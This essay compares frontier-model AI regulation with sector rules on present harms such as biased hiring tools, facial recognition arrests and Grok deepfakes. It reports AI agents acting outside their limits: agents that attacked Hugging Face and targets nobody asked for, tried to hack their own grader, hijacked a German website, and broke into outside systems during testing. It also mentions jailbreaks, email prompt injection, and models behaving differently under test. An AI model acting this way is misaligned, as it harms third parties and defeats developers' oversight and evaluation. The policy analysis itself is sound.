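# Frontier AI rules and sector-specific harms: the dispute over what AI governance should target

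## Two ways to aim AI rules

Governments that want to limit harm from AI can regulate the companies that build the most capable models, or the employers, banks, hospitals and app makers that use AI on people. Several governments have tried some of each, and since about 2023 lawyers, researchers and politicians have argued over which should come first. Critics of rules for model builders say these rules direct attention and law toward machines that might one day escape human control, and away from AI that is already used to reject job applicants, help decide who gets a loan and keep children company.

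California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, imposes duties on developers that train very large models. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models it uses in-house. If a model injures someone after its developer has lost control of it, the developer must report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties apply regardless of what the model is used for.

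New York City's Local Law 144 instead regulates employers. A company may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lists these conditions in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. It began enforcing the law in July 2023 and takes complaints about employers who ignore the conditions. Slides from DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) list statistical modelling and data analytics alongside machine learning, so a fairly simple scoring formula could count as an automated employment decision tool.

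Neither law covers the harms the other targets. A simple program that ranks CVs falls far below SB 53's computing-power threshold, so the California law would not apply, however many good candidates the program rejected. If a very large model escaped its developer's control during in-house testing, Local Law 144 would not apply, because the model was not being used to screen job applicants. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes this as a contrast between "developers", who make models, and "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools on customers or staff.

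### What a rule attaches to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly turned to compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Compute stands in for capability, which is much harder to measure in advance. Legislators count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic step of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer; SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise legislators to keep a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

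Such rules are model-based, meaning that they apply because of some property of the model. Use-based rules apply because of what an AI system is used for, whichever model it runs on. Local Law 144 is a small example. The UK government also leaned toward use-based regulation in 2023, when it proposed a "context-based" approach, arguing that AI's risks depend mainly on where people apply it.

Frontier AI rules can also target companies rather than models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One of their reasons is that rules about models would miss some dangers that arise from a company's conduct. For example, a firm might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an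 employee who then sabotages its safety systems. SB 53 is a hybrid. It uses compute to determine who counts as a frontier developer, and annual revenue above $500 million to determine which of those developers have heavier duties.

Sector regulation overlaps with use-based regulation but is not the same. It sets rules for one field of activity, which that field's own regulator usually enforces. It addresses sector-specific harm, meaning harm from AI in a particular use, such as a biased hiring filter or an unsafe medical tool. Legislators can often regulate a sector's use of AI by amending an existing law. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of AI's role in them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

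A use-based law can also sprawl across many sectors at once. Texas legislators considered a bill in early 2025, HB 1709, that would have demanded risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system had a material effect on someone's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care, education or transport. Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that a small business might have owed the state an impact assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. (That is an unfriendly reading of the bill, but they argue that its wording supports it.)

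Licensing concerns how strict a rule is, and it could in principle be combined with any of these targets. Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before training or releasing a model, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure and reports without prior approval. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues describe in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) how approval might work at each stage. A licence to release would resemble drug regulation, where a company must show test results before it can sell. A licence to develop would resemble the certificate an experimental aircraft needs before it flies, and could require protection against theft before a training run starts. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

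### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Official definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), sets a demanding standard: a system must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but doesn't specify whether they could regain it. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it.

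Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected these definitions and proposed sorting cases of loss of control by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. They call a harmful but easily contained event a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may take great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They worry that loose wording will lead people to raise false alarms over small events and make the subject look speculative.

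The definition of loss of control matters to the dispute over priorities because people using different definitions can disagree about whether an event qualifies, and so about whether loss of control has already happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. If nobody intended that, it easily fits the senators' definition, but it would fit the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* only if regaining control of the agents had been extremely costly or impossible.

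US frontier laws define catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires that the harm come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all the US bills it examined cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and that most also cover loss of control.

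A hiring filter that unfairly rejected a million people would not meet this definition, because it would kill nobody and destroy no property, and its harm would come from a million small decisions. EU rules for the largest models come closer to covering such cases, since they require developers to consider the risks of large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### From licensing proposals to Mythos

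In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, as did Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. That May, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It addressed both frontier AI and sector-specific harms. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists the security of AI systems alongside algorithmic discrimination, privacy and job disruption. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

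The EU AI Act of 2024 also takes both approaches. It regulates high-risk uses, such as hiring, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties after ChatGPT's success surprised them midway through drafting.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harms and to keep a means of shutting their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and consists mainly of publication and reporting requirements. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026.

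The US government changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, then issued *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order offers developers a voluntary government review before release and explicitly states that it does not require licensing. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

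The worry behind this was hacking more than loss of human control over AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how federal concern appears to have shifted from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. Loss of control became a central issue again in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

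### Three claims inside the charge of misdirection

The claim that frontier rules misdirect AI policy can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. People can easily switch between them without noticing.

One claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of loss of control makes people think and care less about harms AI does now, and that those harms get less attention in newspapers and hearings as a result. It predicts that someone who has just read about AI takeover will be less troubled by a biased hiring tool than someone who has not. A survey experiment can test that directly. The effect could also run the other way, if alarm about AI in general makes people readier to believe that a hiring tool is unfair.

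A different claim is that frontier laws use up the time, staff and goodwill that other protections need, or push those protections aside. This could be true even if public opinion stayed the same. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must split limited resources across several streams of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise expect legislators' and regulators' time and technical competence to stay in short supply, but they conclude that the focus should be on the few largest developers, which critics of frontier law would not like. Scarcity alone does not show that frontier work took anything from work on hiring or credit. Stronger evidence would be staff moved, bills dropped or, most directly, a frontier law whose text displaces other law. The usual worry is preemption, where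 federal law overrides state law.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that no longer requires impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to mounting concern about overregulation, which also showed in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and in a European agreement to delay the AI Act. On that account, general hostility to AI rules weakened Colorado's sector protection, and the frontier laws that multiplied over the same period did not crowd it out.

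The remaining claim is that compute thresholds, licences and safety plans miss the harms that matter. One can test this by checking which harms a statute covers. SB 53 does not cover job screening, and its supporters would not dispute that. Anderljung and colleagues say that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader set of policies and that governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems. So the lack of hiring rules in a frontier law is a serious objection only if no other law covers hiring, which leads back to the question of capacity. A more damaging version of the complaint is that the instruments also miss the dangerous models they were meant for, because a model can become dangerous without crossing a compute threshold. That would trouble people who fear loss of control at least as much as people who do not.

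None of the three depends on how likely loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommends continued monitoring. Someone might share that low estimate and still think that a few reporting duties for a handful of very rich companies take nothing from anyone else.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. An employment lawyer might oppose a federal frontier bill because one clause would cancel state hiring law, yet accept compute thresholds as a way to find large models and doubt that headlines about extinction ever changed a juror's or legislator's mind about discrimination. A safety researcher might think the attention and political effort are justified, but consider training compute a poor way to find the models that deserve them.

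## The case for regulating the most capable models at their source

*Frontier AI Regulation* gave this case most of its current form. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models differ from most other software in three ways: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a released model is hard to keep safe, and models spread quickly.

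### Why act before release

Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's overall error rate will fall as they add data and compute, but they have much more trouble predicting which skills it will gain. Anderljung and colleagues point to language models that became able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi quite suddenly as they grew, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. Nobody can test for every skill, and a model can gain new ones after release, when customers train it further or connect it to other software. Users found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. If only intensive testing can reveal what a model can do, someone has to test it before its public release, when only the developer has it.

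Safeguards on a released model are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant hand over its user's private data. And a developer often can't tell harmful use from harmless use, since an advertiser and a propagandist may ask for much the same writing. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to determine whether a developer releases a model freely, with restrictions or not at all.

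Models also spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's parameters on public websites within a week. No regulator can recall copies already on thousands of computers. Even when a developer kept its model private, competitors commonly matched it within a year or two. A thief can also take a model before its release, which is a reason for some duties to begin during development.

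When Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, it did roughly what this argument recommends. But the model's hacking ability was largely expected. Dean Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast expert-level hacking for years. The case for early testing may therefore hold even without sudden jumps in ability, as long as a developer can learn of a dangerous skill before anyone outside can use it.

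### Why not leave it to sector regulators

Sector regulators mostly supervise known companies doing known things, such as banks making loans. Anderljung and colleagues consider sector rules valuable but expect them to miss some of the most severe risks, partly because criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than banks and hospitals.

Loss of control fits the sector approach even less well. An AI agent that copies itself onto other people's computers could cause medical, financial and employment problems, but it doesn't belong to any one of those sectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive would probably form during training, and that a model's users would have little ability to detect or address it. They also point out that a rule about how people use AI would make little sense if the users were the victims, as they would be if a system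 blackmailed them.

Loss of control could also begin inside a laboratory, before any product exists. Small incidents of this kind have already happened. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, models from several developers got into outside systems during testing in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), attributes the Hugging Face incident to a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But a law on how businesses use AI, such as Local Law 144, does not cover a model that is still being tested.

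Another reason for acting early is that some harms can't be put right afterwards. When a chemical plant explodes, insurers and owners can compensate the victims. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability, insurance and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm later. Nobody could do that after human extinction, which leaves only preventive measures, such as licensing, independent testing and a legal power to halt development.

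That argument is strongest for permanent disasters. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could probably recover from that, but liability would still be a poor remedy because few companies could pay for that much damage, and a company that can't pay has less reason to fear being sued.

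### The argument from narrowness

Some people favour frontier rules because they dislike regulation in general. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, set out this view in a list of theses in 2024. He argues that rules based on use or risk, such as the EU AI Act, sound friendlier to markets but often reach much further. He calls a compute threshold that singles out a few laboratories for safety tests and disclosure "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", at least as a temporary measure. Hammond thinks the cost of testing is small for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. He also thinks people can support these rules without believing that very powerful AI is near, because disclosure keeps the government's options open while that question is unsettled.

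The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also sceptical of most regulation, but he calls the case for overseeing the frontier laboratories "overwhelming" in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain’t One*.

The difference in reach is certainly large. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US companies at the frontier, whereas HB 1709, the abandoned Texas bill, would have covered companies in many sectors across the state. (By their own account it exempted businesses that the federal government classes as small, which rather spoils their example of the small business advertising a job. A medium-sized employer might have had the problem.)

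But the number of companies a rule covers is a poor measure of the burden it imposes or the harm it prevents. A rule on five companies affects everyone who uses their models if it delays a release. A rule on ten thousand employers may need to be that broad if they are all screening applicants with AI. Hammond gives a good reason to think that frontier rules directly burden few people, but that doesn't show whether they prevent more harm than sector rules.

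People who suspect that frontier rules come at the expense of other protections will also notice that Hammond wants to combine them with "comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". That is far from the broader set of policies that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. Amodei's position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) is somewhere in between. He wants binding rules for frontier models, but for the technologies that AI will speed up, such as new medicines, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing risks. Support for frontier rules is therefore a poor guide to what a person thinks of rules for hiring or health care.

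### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to regulate at the source, but they take the source to be the company. Their sample statute sets a $1 billion threshold for spending in the previous calendar year or planned spending in the current one. Only spending on models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of reasoning about as well as a typical human or better across many kinds of task, counts toward the threshold. Spending on a narrow system that processes insurance claims would not count.

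Once a company is covered, its duties can extend to all its frontier work, including how it trains and stores models, uses them in-house and checks its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how heavy these duties should be, and say they may disagree with each other about it. The lightest version they describe would require a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, including in models still in training, and to report big decisions made between those dates. A stricter law might require a written protocol for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspection.

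Requiring developers to report every few months has a practical advantage over requiring a report on each "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, and a law with a regular schedule doesn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

They reject model-based triggers partly because training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little compute to fall under the California bill SB 1047. If a law instead applied to any model with a specified dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive people, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for that property.

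Supporters of this approach also argue that use-based triggers fail because legislators would have to foresee what people will do with a general-purpose technology, including in scientific, commercial and military activities that may not exist yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug makers. US law regulates drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Much of financial law instead applies to the whole bank, since a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

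A company could obviously try to evade such a law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. The law's proponents reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the trick would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They have more difficulty with the possibility that dangerous capabilities spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer, except that the leading companies would still need special attention. This is a real weakness, because the speed at which models spread is one of the main reasons for regulating at the source. A spending threshold may only work until developers with smaller budgets catch up.

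Congress has considered a hybrid trigger much like SB 53's. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that a draft bill released in June 2026 would have covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model.

### Who wants what in late 2026

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published proposals for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds.

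Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee, modeled on the authority that supervises US stockbrokers. It would identify frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests and exempt the rest. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling models in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and give those that comply access to frontier models.

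In September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company wants the rules to depend on what models can do rather than on company size, which conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. Amodei also called for a slowdown that month and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

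There is some reason to doubt that the companies would accept much regulation. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and thinks it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

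Outside the companies, demands range from audits to prohibition. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares trying to build AI beyond human level to Russian roulette. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to write good laws, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

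By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

### Would a frontier regulator do any better?

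Even if no sector regulator covers loss of control, a new frontier regulator might not cover it well, as perhaps nobody knows how to.

Regulators face the problem of unexpected capabilities too. If a developer's own staff can overlook a dangerous skill, so can a government tester who has had the model for a month. Anderljung and colleagues themselves quote Amodei as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. They also warn that models can behave differently in tests than in use. A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

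Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own rules. Amodei says that when the company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its own list much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

Ball also objects to licensing, and his objection is harder to dismiss because he favours oversight of frontier developers himself. He doubts that a single licensing body could manage all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over too basic a technology. Axios notes the related fear of regulatory capture. Unlike start-ups, the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get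 through a complicated approval process.

One reply is to narrow the regulator's job. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to his four risks, add protections against political favouritism, and let private testers do the evaluations under government inspection. This is fairly close to the position of Ball, who wants the private sector to do much of the checking. But a regulator confined to four risks is less useful against unforeseen dangers, which were a large part of the reason for testing frontier models early. Hassabis would update the tests roughly every quarter, which would help with new dangers once somebody has noticed them.

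A regulator doesn't have to know more than the developer to be useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Often the developer already knows something that outsiders don't. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The Business Times reports that company officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it. Even without better tests, a regulator might have found out through a legal duty to report such incidents or an evaluator working inside the company. If a report were alarming, the regulator would then need the power to act on it. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in the face of what the bill calls "imminent catastrophic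 risk".

The gap in sector regulation is a good argument for reporting duties, outside evaluators and emergency stop powers. It is a weaker argument for requiring approval before every release, because approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on.

Even a regulator that mainly receives reports needs staff who can understand them, and the US government has few such people. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should therefore start building expertise early, because if they wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

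## The case for putting present harms in particular sectors first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected in a statement for Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). The letter had cited their 2021 paper, which compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that produce plausible text without reference to its meaning. The four researchers complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's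 requests, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real.

Others made the same argument that spring. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial in order to rebut it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, said that fear of future harms can distract from what governments could do now.

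These critics agree that present harms in particular sectors should come first, but they have several separate reasons. Some depend on AI being less capable than its makers claim, and others would hold even if the makers were right.

### The harms they have in mind

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, lists harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. Mitchell told The Indian Express, in *'Ethics precedes regulation'*, that medical AI systems fail more often for women, particularly Black women in the US, partly because the training data contains less about them.

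Making AI causes some harm before anyone uses it. Aguilar's *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) mentions Kenyan content moderators who earn $2 an hour looking at traumatic material, and residents of a historically Black neighbourhood in Memphis who breathe exhaust from the gas turbines that power a supercomputer. The writer Cory Doctorow is more concerned with what AI does to people's jobs. In automation jargon, a "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine. Doctorow calls a worker directed by a machine a "reverse centaur", and Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) gives Uber and Amazon as examples.

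One well-documented case in employment involves iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach students in China online. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the company, alleging that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them was offered an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

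Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter in a security video. They held him for about 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union helped him sue, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition match.

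In the best-known deepfake case, which began in late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

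SB 53 would not have applied to the software that rejected the tutors, which may have been a single line of code enforcing an age limit, or to the Detroit system, because neither was anything like a frontier model. Grok does come from a leading developer, but even three million humiliating pictures fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Known victims

The moral argument begins with people like Williams and has two premises, which critics often treat as one. The first is that people whom AI has already hurt have a stronger claim to help than people it might hurt someday. The second is that AI's present victims are disproportionately poor or marginalised, and that society owes most to those who have least. Mitchell combined the two when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege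 that some of us don't have."

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace part of the dispute to a difference in values. People who worry about loss of control tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and look for whatever would protect the most people. Their critics tend to give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Some critics also argue that well-off people fixate on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

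The premise about known victims is a weaker reason for making new rules than it looks. Compensation goes to people who have already been harmed, but a new rule protects people who haven't been harmed yet. A law against age filters would help future applicants, not the tutors iTutorGroup has already turned away, and nobody can name those applicants or the people who might die in an AI disaster. Legislators do know that this kind of harm happens and will probably continue if they do nothing. The premise is therefore about how sure they can be of a harm, and opponents can answer that a small chance of an enormous loss also deserves attention. Price and Connelly make this case, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

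The argument from priority for the worst-off is harder to answer this way. It gives a reason to care more about a harm that falls on the poor than about one of equal size that falls on everyone. But the poor would die in a global catastrophe too, so the argument is decisive only for people who also think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Bristow and colleagues say that critics generally hold this view and that it is one of the root differences between the two groups.

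### Harms that regulators can measure

Critics also argue that legislators should favour rules whose effects regulators can check. A regulator who suspects a hiring tool of age discrimination can send it pairs of applications that differ only in age and count the rejections in each age group. After a new rule takes effect, the regulator can repeat the test to see whether the gap has closed. No comparable test works for a plan to prevent an AI takeover, because ten years without a takeover could mean either that the plan succeeded or that there was nothing to prevent.

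Bender and Hanna extend the complaint to the research behind the warnings. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but it did not disclose the data, so nobody outside could test this. They want policy to rest on peer-reviewed work by people who don't depend on the industry. The DAIR statement asks for a legal duty to document and disclose training data and model designs, which would make some of that work possible. (It would also be a duty on the builders of models, so the harms-first position doesn't rule out regulation at the source.)

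El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, turns the distinction into a formal ranking. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and says governments should deal with them immediately. He classes misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself as speculative risks, with no observed cases, and he thinks attention to them leads governments to misdirect money and effort.

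The ranking does not cleanly separate current harms from predicted ones. His figure for the current impact of job losses is more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost to AI. He also wrote in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but the attack was an observed case of AI agents acting against their developer's intentions.

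The harms that are easiest to measure are not always the most important. An age filter is easy to test for because it treats similar people differently, and testers can count those differences. It is much harder to establish whether millions of conversations with chatbots have shifted what voters believe, although that harm could be greater. Regulators who insisted on measurable results might neglect it, and there is some evidence that companies already do.

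### Who chooses the risks

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a document about the risks of its most capable models. The framework tracked four kinds of risk, each on a scale from low to critical: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, explaining that the framework was for preventing severe harm, which it now defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, without published thresholds or advance commitments.

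Then in May 2026 much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a new document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Andrew Maynard, who recounts this history in The Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), sees little sign that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the intervening year. He thinks the list changed because regulators had begun to influence it. European rules probably had more influence than Californian ones, since SB 53 does not cover manipulation.

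Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in companies' own frameworks: whether a risk is measurable, whether it is severe enough, whether someone can audit it, and how much addressing it would put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. Risks that fail these filters become "orphan risks", which may matter a great deal to society but are not covered by the company's safety processes. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". His main example is harmful manipulation, which most of the companies leave out when they have a choice, even though they write about it fluently where the law requires it.

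(Maynard had an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, write an earlier version of the paper. He was unhappy with it and spent three days rewriting it alone.)

This is good evidence for the critics' claim that companies choose which risks to answer for. OpenAI can defend its choice, since a framework for preventing the worst disasters needs some cut-off, and the company did not abandon work on persuasion. But it set the cut-off itself and could move it. The episode also suggests that frontier law is of some use against present harms, because rules for the largest models put manipulation back on the list. The practical benefit is less clear, since listing a risk in a compliance document does not by itself protect anyone, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its other work.

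Orphan risks can persist under regulation if the law selects risks by the same criteria companies use. SB 53, for example, also has a severity threshold. A regulator who accepts only risks with an established test will leave out roughly the same risks the companies did. Maynard proposes defining risk more broadly, as a threat to anything people value, so that damage to someone's dignity or autonomy counts even when nobody can quantify it.

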